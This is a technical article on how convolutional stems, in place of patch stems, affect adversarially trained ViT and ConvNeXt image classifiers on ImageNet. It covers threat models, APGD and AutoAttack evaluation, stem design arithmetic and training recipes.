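# Convolutional stems and hybrid convolution–attention designs in adversarially robust ImageNet models

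## Patches, convolutions and adversarial training: what the reader needs first

An adversarially robust image classifier is a neural network that still labels a photograph correctly after an attacker has altered the pixels, within a stated limit, to cause an error. Much of the research on such networks has used tiny images, such as the 32×32-pixel ones in the CIFAR-10 dataset. ImageNet is harder and takes more computation, because it has 1,000 object classes and about 1.2 million training photographs, which networks usually process at 224×224 pixels. Since 2020, designers of ImageNet networks have also had two competing operations to build with, convolution and attention.

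Convolution slides a small grid of weights (the kernel) over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the distance in pixels between successive positions. Self-attention computes each output as a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the content of those positions. A network's first few layers form the stem, which turns pixels into the feature map or list of vectors that later layers process. Everything between the stem and the final classifier is the trunk. The stem accounts for a small share of the network's computation, so changing it adds little computation overall.

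### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies a text-processing network to images with as few changes as possible. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, so ViT cuts the image into disjoint square patches of P×P pixels. An image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches. With P = 16, a 224×224 image becomes a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers across the three colour channels. The network flattens each patch into a row and multiplies it by a learned matrix **E** with 768 rows and D columns, where D is the width of the transformer (384 in the small model ViT-S, 768 in ViT-B). ViT then puts an extra learned token in front, which it later uses to predict the class, and adds a learned position vector to every token.

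This patch stem is the same thing as a single convolution with a 16×16 kernel and a stride of 16. Such a layer has D kernels of 768 weights each. Because the stride equals the kernel size, the stops tile the image without overlap or gap, and channel d of the output at grid position (i, j) is

$$z_{ij,d}=\sum_{a=0}^{15}\sum_{b=0}^{15}\sum_{c=1}^{3} W_d(a,b,c)\;x(16i+a,\;16j+b,\;c).$$

That is the flattened patch times column d of **E**, if the column lists the weights of kernel W_d in the same order. Two neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a patch border therefore never enter the same sum, and only the trunk can relate them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at initialisation, so ViT must learn all spatial relations between patches from data.

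Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced ConvNeXt in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. They started from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and changed it step by step, without adding attention, towards the layout of Swin, a transformer that attends within local windows. One step replaced ResNet's stem, an overlapping 7×7 convolution of stride 2 and a pooling layer that together shrink the image fourfold, with a patch stem using 4×4 patches. Accuracy barely changed, going from 79.4% to 79.5%.

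In the smallest model, ConvNeXt-T, the stem produces a 56×56 grid with 96 channels. The trunk has four stages of 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks. Between stages, a 2×2 convolution with stride 2 halves the grid's height and width and doubles the channels, so the last stage has a 7×7 grid with 768 channels. Each block begins with a 7×7 depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately and so mixes information only across space. Two 1×1 convolutions then mix the channels at each location.

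Liu and colleagues also built an Isotropic ConvNeXt. "Isotropic" means that the trunk keeps one resolution and one width throughout, as ViT does. The network cuts the image into 16×16 patches like ViT and runs the resulting 14×14 grid through identical blocks, with depthwise convolution where ViT has attention. It therefore lies between the other two, and a comparison across all three can help separate the effect of attention from the effect of the trunk's shape. Liu and colleagues give these figures for ordinary training on ImageNet (FLOPs count arithmetic operations per image, in billions):

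| Network | Patch size | Grid in the trunk | Mixes positions by | Parameters | FLOPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 16×16 | 14×14 throughout | self-attention | 22M | 4.6 | 79.8% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 16×16 | 14×14 throughout | depthwise convolution | 22M | 4.3 | 79.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 4×4 | 56×56 down to 7×7 | depthwise convolution | 29M | 4.5 | 82.1% |

### Training on attacked images

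A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, the set of perturbations the attacker may use. In this literature, a norm and a radius define the threat model, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to the radius. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes. The usual ImageNet radii are 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (Croce and Hein, 2022) and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) both used all three.

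These sets overlap, but none contains another. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. The ℓ∞ limit allows an attacker to shift every value by 4/255, but that shift has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 and an ℓ1 size of about 2,361, far outside the other two limits. An ℓ2 budget of 2 allows an attacker to change four values from 0 to 1, and an ℓ1 budget of 75 allows the same change to 75 values. The ℓ∞ limit rules out both changes. So when researchers train a network against ℓ∞ attacks only (the seen attacks) and test it with ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks (the unseen ones), the network faces large changes to a few values for the first time.

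Adversarial training is the standard way to obtain robust networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2017 paper behind the method, poses it as a min-max problem, which Singh and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon_p}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, y_i is the correct label of image x_i, and the loss 𝓛 is large when the network is wrong. The inner maximum finds the most damaging allowed perturbation δ for each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images and then updates the weights on them as usual. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this with Danskin's theorem, which says that for continuously differentiable functions, the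 negative gradient at an inner maximiser is a descent direction for the whole problem. Training a deep network uses only an estimate of the maximiser, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). From the current image, PGD moves a step in the direction that raises the loss, then projects the result back into the permitted set:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_{\mathcal S}\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(x^{(k)})\big).$$

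For ℓ∞ the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that results depend heavily on the fixed step size η and that the loss tends to stall after a few iterations. Their replacement, APGD (Auto-PGD), starts with a step of twice the radius and adds momentum. At fixed checkpoints (iterations 22, 41, 57 and so on in a run of 100), it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved over a stretch in which the step size stayed the same. After each halving it restarts from the best point found so far. With cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 robust models.

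Even with a good step size, PGD can fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is then close to zero. A fragile network can therefore appear robust. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing the network's output scores by a constant. This changed no predictions, but PGD then fooled the network on far more images. They therefore added a second loss that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. This loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

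AutoAttack, the standard test, combines four attacks: APGD on cross-entropy, APGD on a version of the ratio loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that remain correctly classified after all four. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, 13 of them scored over ten points below their reported robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues train with two steps of APGD and test with AutoAttack on the same 5,000 ImageNet validation images that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses. With that many images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so a difference of less than a point between two designs may be sampling noise.

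### What a convolutional stem did for ordinary training

Researchers introduced the convolutional stem to ViTs to make them easier to train, not to defend against attacks. ViTs needed long training schedules and the AdamW optimiser, whereas convolutional networks did well with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). ViTs were also sensitive to small changes in learning rate. In *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better*, Xiao, Singh and colleagues (2021) suspected that the patch stem caused these problems. Its 16×16 kernel with a stride of 16 was unusual by the standards of convolutional networks, whose designers had long since settled on a few stacked 3×3 kernels with a stride of 2.

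They replaced that single layer with a short stack of overlapping 3×3 convolutions and a final 1×1 convolution, which together reduce the image to the same 14×14 grid in steps. The new stem takes about as much compute as one transformer block, so they removed one block from the trunk (leaving 11 instead of 12 in most sizes). At the size close to ViT-S, the two versions are similar: 3.9 against 4.0 billion FLOPs, 18.5 against 17.8 million parameters, and 3.8 against 3.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. Any difference in behaviour therefore has to come from replacing one block with the convolutional stem, not from extra compute.

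With the patch stem, switching from AdamW to SGD reduced accuracy by up to 10 points, and SGD runs on long schedules often failed to converge. With the convolutional stem, the gap between optimizers was smaller at every model size and schedule, and fell below 0.2 points for larger models trained for long. Xiao and colleagues also trained 64 copies of each model with randomly drawn learning rates and weight decays. For SGD at 18 billion FLOPs, about 60% of the convolutional-stem runs came within 4 points of the best result, compared with fewer than 20% of the patch-stem runs. Most of the patch-stem runs never converged. The convolutional stem also sped up convergence. After 50 epochs (passes through the training set), the smallest patch-stem model was still 10 points short of its 400-epoch accuracy, while the convolutional-stem model of the same size was about 6 points short.

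Final accuracy improved at every size. Each entry below gives the percentage error rate with the patch stem, then with the convolutional stem. The last column shows results with added pre-training on ImageNet-21k, a larger set of 14 million images.

| Model size (billion FLOPs) | 100 epochs | 400 epochs | With ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.2 → 28.6 | 27.7 → 24.7 | not reported |
| 4 | 23.3 → 20.9 | 19.6 → 18.6 | 20.6 → 18.8 |
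| 18 | 19.9 → 18.4 | 17.9 → 17.0 | 16.4 → 15.1 |
| 36 | 19.9 → 18.3 | 18.2 → 16.8 | 15.1 → 14.2 |

The convolutional stem helps partly by making the network converge faster. At 4 billion FLOPs, the gain falls from 2.4 points after 100 epochs to 1.0 after 400. But some gain remains, and at the largest model size it barely changes (1.6 points and 1.4), so the stem seems to do more than speed up convergence.

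More convolution does not always improve a ViT. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had earlier used most of a ResNet-50, about 40 convolutional layers, as the input stage of a ViT, and Xiao and colleagues note that this version did no better than the default ViT. The 2020 paper calls this model a hybrid, but its trunk is pure attention, so it is better described as a ViT with a very deep convolutional stem. A true hybrid has both convolution and attention in the trunk. The light stem also did not eliminate all training instability. In preliminary runs at 72 billion FLOPs, the training error spiked at random, and the model with the convolutional stem recovered more slowly than the one without it. Xiao and colleagues were able to train it by lowering the weight decay and freezing a stem taken from a smaller trained model.

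Adversarial training puts more strain on these weak points. The perturbed images change whenever the weights change, so the training data keeps shifting as the network learns. Each attack step also adds a forward and backward pass, so an epoch with two-step attacks takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary one, which makes long schedules hard to run. Some runs fail outright. Singh and colleagues report that Bai, Mei, Yuille and Xie saw adversarially trained ViTs collapse under heavy augmentation (strong random distortion and blending of the training images), and that Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal saw ConvNeXt diverge unless they left out heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues' own attempt to adversarially train a ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation also failed.

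A stem that makes ViTs converge sooner and tolerate less carefully tuned settings might therefore help more in adversarial training than it did in ordinary training, and Singh and colleagues tested this. There was less reason to expect a benefit for ConvNeXt, because its patches are only 4×4 pixels, it is easier to train than a ViT, and replacing its overlapping stem with a patch stem had changed its ordinary accuracy by only a tenth of a point.

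## How to build the stem

A replacement stem must output the same grid size and number of channels as the patch stem, because the trunk is unchanged. In a ViT with 16×16 patches, the stem must reduce a 224×224 image to a 14×14 grid, which means halving its height and width four times. ConvNeXt's trunk takes a 56×56 grid, so its stem must halve them only twice. A ViT stem therefore does not fit ConvNeXt, and Singh and colleagues used a different design for each.

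### The stem for vision transformers

For ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, Singh and colleagues used the stem layout from Xiao and colleagues' 4-billion-FLOP model. The stem has four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2, which output 48, 96, 192 and 384 channels. Each layer pads its input by one pixel on every side and halves the grid's height and width, from 224×224 to 112×112, 56×56, 28×28 and finally 14×14. Each position in the final grid depends on a 31×31-pixel window of the image. Neighbouring windows start 16 pixels apart, so they overlap by 15 pixels, whereas neighbouring patches do not overlap.

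The two versions use different normalisation and activation functions between the convolutions. Xiao and colleagues followed each 3×3 convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales a channel by its mean and variance over the whole batch of images, and then with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Singh and colleagues used LayerNorm, which rescales with values from the same image only, and GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The trunks of ViT and ConvNeXt already use LayerNorm and GELU. There is also some reason to prefer GELU here, since Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which smooth activation functions made adversarially trained ImageNet models more robust. They report no adversarial training with batch normalisation and ReLU in the stem. In ordinary training, the choice of normalisation hardly matters. Replacing batch normalisation with LayerNorm raised the 4-billion-FLOP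 model's error after 100 epochs from 20.9% to 21.1%.

The original stem has four 3×3 convolutions followed by a 1×1 convolution, which is easy to leave out. This last layer has no normalisation or activation after it. It multiplies the channels at each position by a learned matrix to project them to the transformer's width. Singh and colleagues describe four convolutions, each with LayerNorm and GELU, but don't mention a projection. The published model sizes show whether their stem includes one.

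A k×k convolution with c_in input and c_out output channels has k² · c_in · c_out weights, leaving aside a few biases. It uses each weight once per output position, so on an h×w output grid it performs

$$k^2\, c_{\text{in}}\, c_{\text{out}}\, h\, w$$

operations, if a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one. For ViT-S this gives:

| Layer | Output grid | Output channels | Weights | Operations (millions) |
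|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, stride 2 | 112×112 | 48 | 1,296 | 16.3 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 56×56 | 96 | 41,472 | 130.1 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 28×28 | 192 | 165,888 | 130.1 |
| 3×3, stride 2 | 14×14 | 384 | 663,552 | 130.1 |
| *Four convolutions together* | | | 872,208 | 406.4 |
| 1×1 projection | 14×14 | 384 | 147,456 | 28.9 |
| *With the projection* | | | 1,019,664 | 435.3 |
| Patch stem (16×16, stride 16) | 14×14 | 384 | 294,912 | 57.8 |

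Three of the layers take the same amount of compute because doubling both the input and output channels quadruples the weights, while halving the grid's height and width leaves a quarter of the positions. The first layer takes little compute because its input has only three channels.

The new stem used by Singh and colleagues almost certainly included the projection, because their reported totals match only when it is counted. They report that the stem raises ViT-S from 22.05 to 22.78 million parameters and from 4.61 to 4.99 billion FLOPs. The four convolutions alone would add 577,296 weights and 349 million operations, for totals of 22.63 million and 4.96 billion. Including the projection brings the increase to 724,752 weights and 378 million operations. Biases and LayerNorm add about 2,000 parameters, which gives the reported totals. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S grows by the same amounts with the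 same stem.

The projection also has a plausible function, which is to let token entries be strongly negative when the network adds the position vectors. GELU alone can output large positive values but nothing below about −0.17. The patch stem is a plain matrix multiplication, so it has no such restriction. Xiao and colleagues left the last layer without an activation for this kind of consistency with the patch stem.

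The same check resolves an ambiguity about ViT-B, whose transformer is 768 channels wide. Singh and colleagues say they kept the ViT-S stem and scaled the output of its final layer to 768, which could refer to the fourth 3×3 convolution or the 1×1 projection. Widening the fourth convolution would give the model at least 0.95 million more parameters and 0.42 billion more FLOPs, but the reported gains are 0.57 million and 0.35 billion. Keeping all four convolutions unchanged and using the projection to map 384 channels to 768 gives 0.58 million and 0.35 billion. The same rule reproduces the reported size of ViT-M, which is 512 channels wide, to within rounding. Every ViT size therefore uses the four convolutions of ViT-S, with the projection's output set to the width of the transformer.

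Xiao and colleagues scaled the stem differently. For a model the size of ViT-B (18 billion FLOPs), they used six 3×3 convolutions before the projection, with 64, 128, 128, 256, 256 and 512 channels and strides of 2, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. This stem takes about 1.7 billion operations, while the stem of the adversarially trained ViT-B takes less than 0.5 billion. It is unknown whether the heavier stem would improve robustness, because Singh and colleagues compared ViT stems only on ViT-S, to save computation.

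They also kept all the transformer blocks, whereas Xiao and colleagues removed one to offset the stem's computation. The ViT-S model with the convolutional stem is larger than the original, but removing a block, which has about 1.8 million parameters, would have made it smaller. In the matched ViT-S pairs, the model with the convolutional stem uses an extra 0.38 billion FLOPs, which is close to a twelfth of 4.61 billion and roughly the computation of one block. A designer with a fixed compute budget can drop a block, but the adversarial results come from models that kept all their blocks.

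### The stem for ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt-T needs only two 3×3 convolutions with stride 2, each followed by LayerNorm and GELU. They output 48 and 96 channels, and each position in the resulting 56×56 grid depends on 7×7 pixels instead of 4×4. Singh and colleagues chose the 3×3 kernels after trying larger ones in the first layer.

The standard patch stem has 4 × 4 × 3 × 96 = 4,608 weights, while the two convolutions have 1,296 + 41,472 = 42,768. The difference adds only about 0.1% to the network's 28.59 million parameters, giving the reported 28.63 million. The convolutions also add 132 million operations, raising the total from 4.47 billion FLOPs to the reported 4.60 billion. A 1×1 projection would have raised it to 4.63 billion, so this stem has none, and the trunk receives the output of the last GELU directly.

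For ConvNeXt-B, whose trunk starts with 128 channels, Singh and colleagues added a layer to the stem, giving three convolutions that output 64, 96 and 128 channels. The first two have stride 2. The third has stride 1 because another halving would make the trunk's input grid too small. The stem has 167,616 weights, up from 6,144 in the original, which matches the reported increase from 88.59 to 88.75 million parameters for the whole network. The layers as described give 15.90 billion FLOPs for the whole network, slightly below the reported 15.97 billion.

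Small images also require smaller strides. When Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their robust ConvNeXts on 32×32 CIFAR images, they set the stride to 1 in both stem convolutions and in the first downsampling layer of the trunk. Otherwise the usual 32-fold reduction would have shrunk the image to a single position before the last stage. Changing the stride of a 3×3 convolution does not change the shape of its weights, so the network can keep the stem weights it learned on ImageNet.

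### What the stem costs

Singh and colleagues report these totals for the patch stem and then the convolutional stem:

| Network | FLOPs (billions) | Change | Parameters (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 4.47 → 4.60 | +2.9% | 28.59 → 28.63 | +0.1% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 8.70 → 8.79 | +1.0% | 50.10 → 50.33 | +0.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 15.38 → 15.97 | +3.8% | 88.59 → 88.75 | +0.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 4.29 → 4.67 | +8.8% | 22.31 → 23.04 | +3.3% |
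| ViT-S | 4.61 → 4.99 | +8.1% | 22.05 → 22.78 | +3.3% |
| ViT-M | 8.01 → 8.38 | +4.7% | 38.85 → 39.5 | +1.7% |
| ViT-B | 17.58 → 17.93 | +2.0% | 86.57 → 87.14 | +0.6% |

In ViTs, the convolutional stem adds a nearly constant 0.35 to 0.38 billion FLOPs, so its share of the total computation falls as the trunk grows. ConvNeXt-B is an exception because its third convolution works on a 56×56 grid.

The ConvNeXt-S row of the published table is unreliable. It gives the rise in FLOPs as 1.7%, but the two totals beside it differ by 1.0%. The ConvNeXt-T stem would also fit ConvNeXt-S, because both trunks start with 96 channels, but it would add 0.13 billion FLOPs and 0.04 million parameters, not the 0.09 billion and 0.23 million implied by the table. The increase is small by any of these figures.

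Operation counts understate the memory a convolutional stem uses in training. In ViT-S, the output of the first convolution alone holds 112 × 112 × 48 = 602,112 values per image, eight times as many as the 14×14 grid of tokens holds. Such intermediate values have to be kept for the backward pass, so if a patch-stem ViT already fills the GPU, switching to a convolutional stem may require a smaller batch size.

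### Choosing among stems for ViT-S

A ViT stem can spread the sixteenfold reduction over its layers in many ways. Singh and colleagues tried four alternatives to the original layout, varying the number of channels in the early layers and how soon the grid shrinks. None of the alternatives required more computation. In each trial, the trunk started from ordinary pre-trained weights and the stem from random ones, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks began immediately. In the table, "clean" means accuracy on unperturbed images, and the other columns show robust accuracy at the usual radii, all in percent.

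| Convolutions in the stem (output channels) | FLOPs (billions) | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem | 4.61 | 65.1 | 39.2 | 37.4 | 16.5 |
| Original layout: four 3×3, stride 2 (48, 96, 192, 384) | 4.99 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 27.0 |
| Narrow: four 3×3, stride 2 (48, 48, 48, 384) | 4.71 | 64.8 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 28.3 |
| Two-layer: two 7×7, stride 4 (48, 384) | 4.78 | 64.5 | 40.3 | 46.2 | 32.3 |
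| Early reduction: 7×7, stride 4 (48); two 3×3, stride 2 (96, 192); 3×3, stride 1 (384) | 4.84 | 64.7 | 40.4 | 46.4 | 32.6 |
| Earliest reduction: two 7×7, stride 4 (48, 96); two 3×3, stride 1 (192, 384) | 4.81 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |

These FLOP counts provide further evidence for the 1×1 projection. Without it, the original, narrow, two-layer and earliest-reduction stems would each come out 0.03 billion below the reported total, and with it all four agree to two decimals. (The early-reduction stem comes to 4.80 billion even with the projection, slightly under the reported 4.84.)

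The original layout has the highest accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, 43.3%, and is the only stem that raises clean accuracy above that of the patch stem. Keeping the first three layers at 48 channels lowers ℓ∞ accuracy to 41.1%, and restoring the widths but starting with a 7×7 convolution of stride 4 lowers it to 40.4%. Doing all the downsampling in two such layers gives 39.3%, which is not meaningfully better than the patch stem's 39.2% on a 5,000-image test.

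The original layout uses the most computation of the six, which could account for part of its lead. But computation cannot explain the order of the others, because the narrow stem uses the least of the convolutional stems and has the second-highest ℓ∞ accuracy.

Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks follows nearly the opposite trend, rising from 27.0% with the original layout to 33.2% with the earliest reduction, about twice the patch stem's 16.5%. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks stays between 45.3% and 46.4% for every convolutional stem. Selecting stems only by accuracy under the seen attack would have ruled out the earliest-reduction stem.

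Singh and colleagues chose the original layout, and the results support that choice for a model that has to withstand ℓ∞ attacks. The case is weaker if the attacker can choose any of the three norms. Robust accuracy against such an attacker cannot exceed the lowest of the three columns, which is always ℓ1 here, so it is at most 27.0% with the original layout. The early-reduction stem raises that limit to 32.6% but lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.9 points and clean accuracy by 3.3 points. It would be the more interesting candidate for general robustness.

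The early-reduction stem is only a candidate because the trials left out a step of the final recipe. Singh and colleagues put their chosen stems through ordinary training before adversarial training. When they did this for two ConvNeXt-T stems that had looked different in the same kind of trial, the difference nearly disappeared. The ViT-S alternatives never had that step, so some of their advantage under ℓ1 attacks could disappear too. A designer who wants that advantage should train both the early-reduction stem and the original layout with the full recipe and compare them again.

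### Two or three layers for ConvNeXt-B

ConvNeXt-B was too large for this kind of search, so Singh and colleagues compared only two convolutional stems with the patch stem. The two-layer stem follows ConvNeXt-T, and its layers have 64 and 128 channels.

| Stem for ConvNeXt-B | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem | 75.6 | 54.3 | 48.5 | 23.7 |
| Two convolutions (64, 128) | 75.2 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 24.0 |
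| Three convolutions (64, 96, 128) | 75.3 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 24.7 |

The ℓ∞ figures differ by at most 0.2 points, well within the sampling error of about 0.7 points. If only the attack seen in training matters, the patch stem is the sensible choice for this model because it needs less compute and already has pre-trained weights. The three-layer stem adds 1.6 points under ℓ2 and 1.0 under ℓ1, so it is the better option if unseen attacks matter, though gains this small from single training runs are not reliable.

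The third layer more than doubles the stem's added computation, from about 0.23 to 0.52 billion operations by the formula above, and the evidence for it is even weaker. The comparison between two and three layers may be unfair. The three-layer results come from the final ConvNeXt-B, which had 50 epochs of ordinary training with its new stem before adversarial training, while Singh and colleagues say their design trials started from a random stem. If that includes the two-layer version, some of its 1.2-point deficit under ℓ2 may come from the starting weights rather than the missing layer.

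## How to initialise and train a model with a new stem

Public model libraries offer trained weights for ViT and ConvNeXt with patch stems, but Singh and colleagues found none for their versions with a convolutional stem. They therefore trained these models briefly with standard training, so that adversarial training could start from a network that already classified clean images well.

### The procedure

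1. Load weights from ordinary ImageNet training into every layer except the stem. Singh and colleagues took most of theirs from timm, a public library of image models (`convnext_tiny.fb_in1k` for ConvNeXt-T, `deit_small_patch16_224` for ViT-S).
2. Give the stem random weights and train the network on clean images with heavy augmentation, for 100 epochs if it has fewer than 30 million parameters and for 50 if it is larger. Keep the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy.
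3. From that checkpoint, train adversarially for 50 to 300 epochs, attacking each batch with two steps of APGD.
4. Choose the final checkpoint by its robust accuracy on images outside the test set. Singh and colleagues set aside 4,000 for this purpose.

Step 2 brought the clean accuracy of all seven convolutional-stem models to within 0.5 to 1.1 points of their patch-stem originals. A network that keeps its patch stem doesn't need this step.

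The stem-design trials skipped step 2, the clean stage, so they give a rough idea of what it adds. With 50 epochs of adversarial training, including the clean stage raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 43.3% to 44.0% for ViT-S and from 46.2% to 47.5% for ConvNeXt-T. Accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 27.0% to 25.9% for ViT-S and from 27.7% to 24.6% for ConvNeXt-T. These are single runs, but they suggest that the clean stage adds only about a point under the attack used in training and may reduce accuracy under ℓ1 attacks.

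The settings for adversarial training were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Attack | APGD on cross-entropy, 2 steps, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 |
| Optimiser | AdamW, momentum terms 0.9 and 0.95 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | linear rise to 0.001, then cosine decay |
| Length of the rise | 10 epochs in runs of 50 or 100, 20 epochs in runs of 250 or 300 |
| Batch size | 1,392 (small models), 1,024 (medium), 864 (ViT-B), 756 (ConvNeXt-B) |
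| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| MixUp and CutMix | both on, MixUp strength 0.8 |
| RandAugment | 2 layers, magnitude 9, probability 0.5 |
| Random erasing | probability 0.25 |
| Stochastic depth | none |

MixUp blends two training images and their labels, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, and random erasing blanks out a rectangle. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

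Singh and colleagues also kept a running average of the weights. They give its decay rate as 0.9999 in one place and 0.999 in another, but the discrepancy hardly matters because they saw little or no effect of averaging on robustness. Label smoothing is not critical either, since values of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 gave ℓ∞ accuracies within 0.2 points of each other.

### What each part of the recipe adds

Singh and colleagues added the parts one at a time, starting from random weights, random cropping as the only augmentation, and 50 epochs. These are the results for the three small networks with convolutional stems, in percent:

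| Training | ConvNeXt-T clean | ConvNeXt-T ℓ∞ | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S clean | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S ℓ∞ | ViT-S clean | ViT-S ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation | 64.2 | 37.6 | 62.1 | 33.5 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| + clean pre-training | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 71.2 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 69.1 | 47.5 | 69.5 | 42.1 | 69.9 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 72.7 | 49.5 | 70.2 | 45.9 | 72.5 | 48.1 |

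Clean pre-training adds 9.9 points of ℓ∞ accuracy for ViT-S, 8.3 for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and 4.6 for ConvNeXt-T. A pre-trained network has almost no robustness, but its loss on clean images is already low. Singh and colleagues think this helps most in the first stages of adversarial training. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pre-training, because the pre-trained networks also had 100 clean epochs and the training that produced the downloaded weights, while the others had only 50 adversarial epochs.

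A larger pre-training set brought no further benefit. When Singh and colleagues initialised patch-stem networks with ImageNet-21k weights, ℓ∞ accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*. Ordinary pre-training raised the robust accuracy of ViT-B by about 16 points on average, but pre-training on ImageNet-21k gave slightly worse results than pre-training on ImageNet-1k.

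With 50 epochs of training, heavy augmentation adds 5.3 points for ConvNeXt-T, but only 0.3 for Isotropic ConvNeXt-S and nothing for ViT-S, which also loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Extending training to 300 epochs then adds about 4 points for each isotropic network and 2.0 for ConvNeXt-T.

Singh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. Augmentation changes each photograph before the attack changes it again, so the network has more variants to fit in only 50 passes over the data. Isotropic networks are already harder to train and need more passes before the added variety helps them. The drop in ViT-S's clean accuracy, and its recovery to 72.5% after 300 epochs, fit this explanation. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S follows the same pattern but has no attention, so attention can't be the cause, and the shape of the trunk is a more likely one.

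Singh and colleagues report no 300-epoch run with basic augmentation, so some of the late gain could come from longer training alone. Indirect evidence suggests that longer training needs stronger augmentation to help. Mo and colleagues doubled their training from 40 to 80 epochs with only random crops and flips, and neither ViT-B nor Swin-B became more robust. But they worked with small datasets, where networks overfit sooner.

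For a ViT-S trained for 50 epochs, random cropping is a reasonable choice. It gives 44.3% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 44.0% for heavy augmentation, and has better clean accuracy. Heavy augmentation is still better under ℓ1 attacks, at 25.9% compared with 23.2%.

### Attack steps and training cost

A run takes epochs × (attack steps + 1) passes per image, counting a forward and a backward pass together as one. The first row of this table is a ConvNeXt-T from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022), and the other rows are from Singh and colleagues. The column that includes step 2 adds the 100 clean epochs for a new stem, which the published comparison leaves out.

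| ConvNeXt-T | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Including step 2 | ℓ∞ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, light recipe | 110 | 1 | 220 | 220 | 44.4% |
| Patch stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 150 | 46.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 46.4% |
| Convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 250 | 47.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
| Convolutional stem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 50.2% |

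Singh and colleagues point out that their 100-pass run beats the 220-pass light recipe with less than half the compute. If the clean stage is included, the two use nearly equal compute, though the 100-pass run keeps its 2-point advantage. Anyone who keeps the patch stem and downloads the weights still gets the saving.

Returns diminish quickly after that. Going from 150 to 900 passes adds 2.0 points, and a third attack step then adds 0.7 for another 300 passes. For ConvNeXt-B trained for 250 epochs, the third step adds only 0.14 points and lowers clean accuracy from 75.9% to 75.2%. A second step is easier to justify because it raises the 50-epoch ConvNeXt-T by 1.1 points over one-step training, although it lowers clean accuracy from 71.0% to 69.1%.

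Using APGD instead of plain PGD matters about as much as adding the second attack step. In a patch-stem ConvNeXt-T trained with two steps, APGD gave 46.5% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ and 71.0% clean accuracy, while PGD gave 45.4% and 72.8%. Both changes make the training attack stronger, which raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy.

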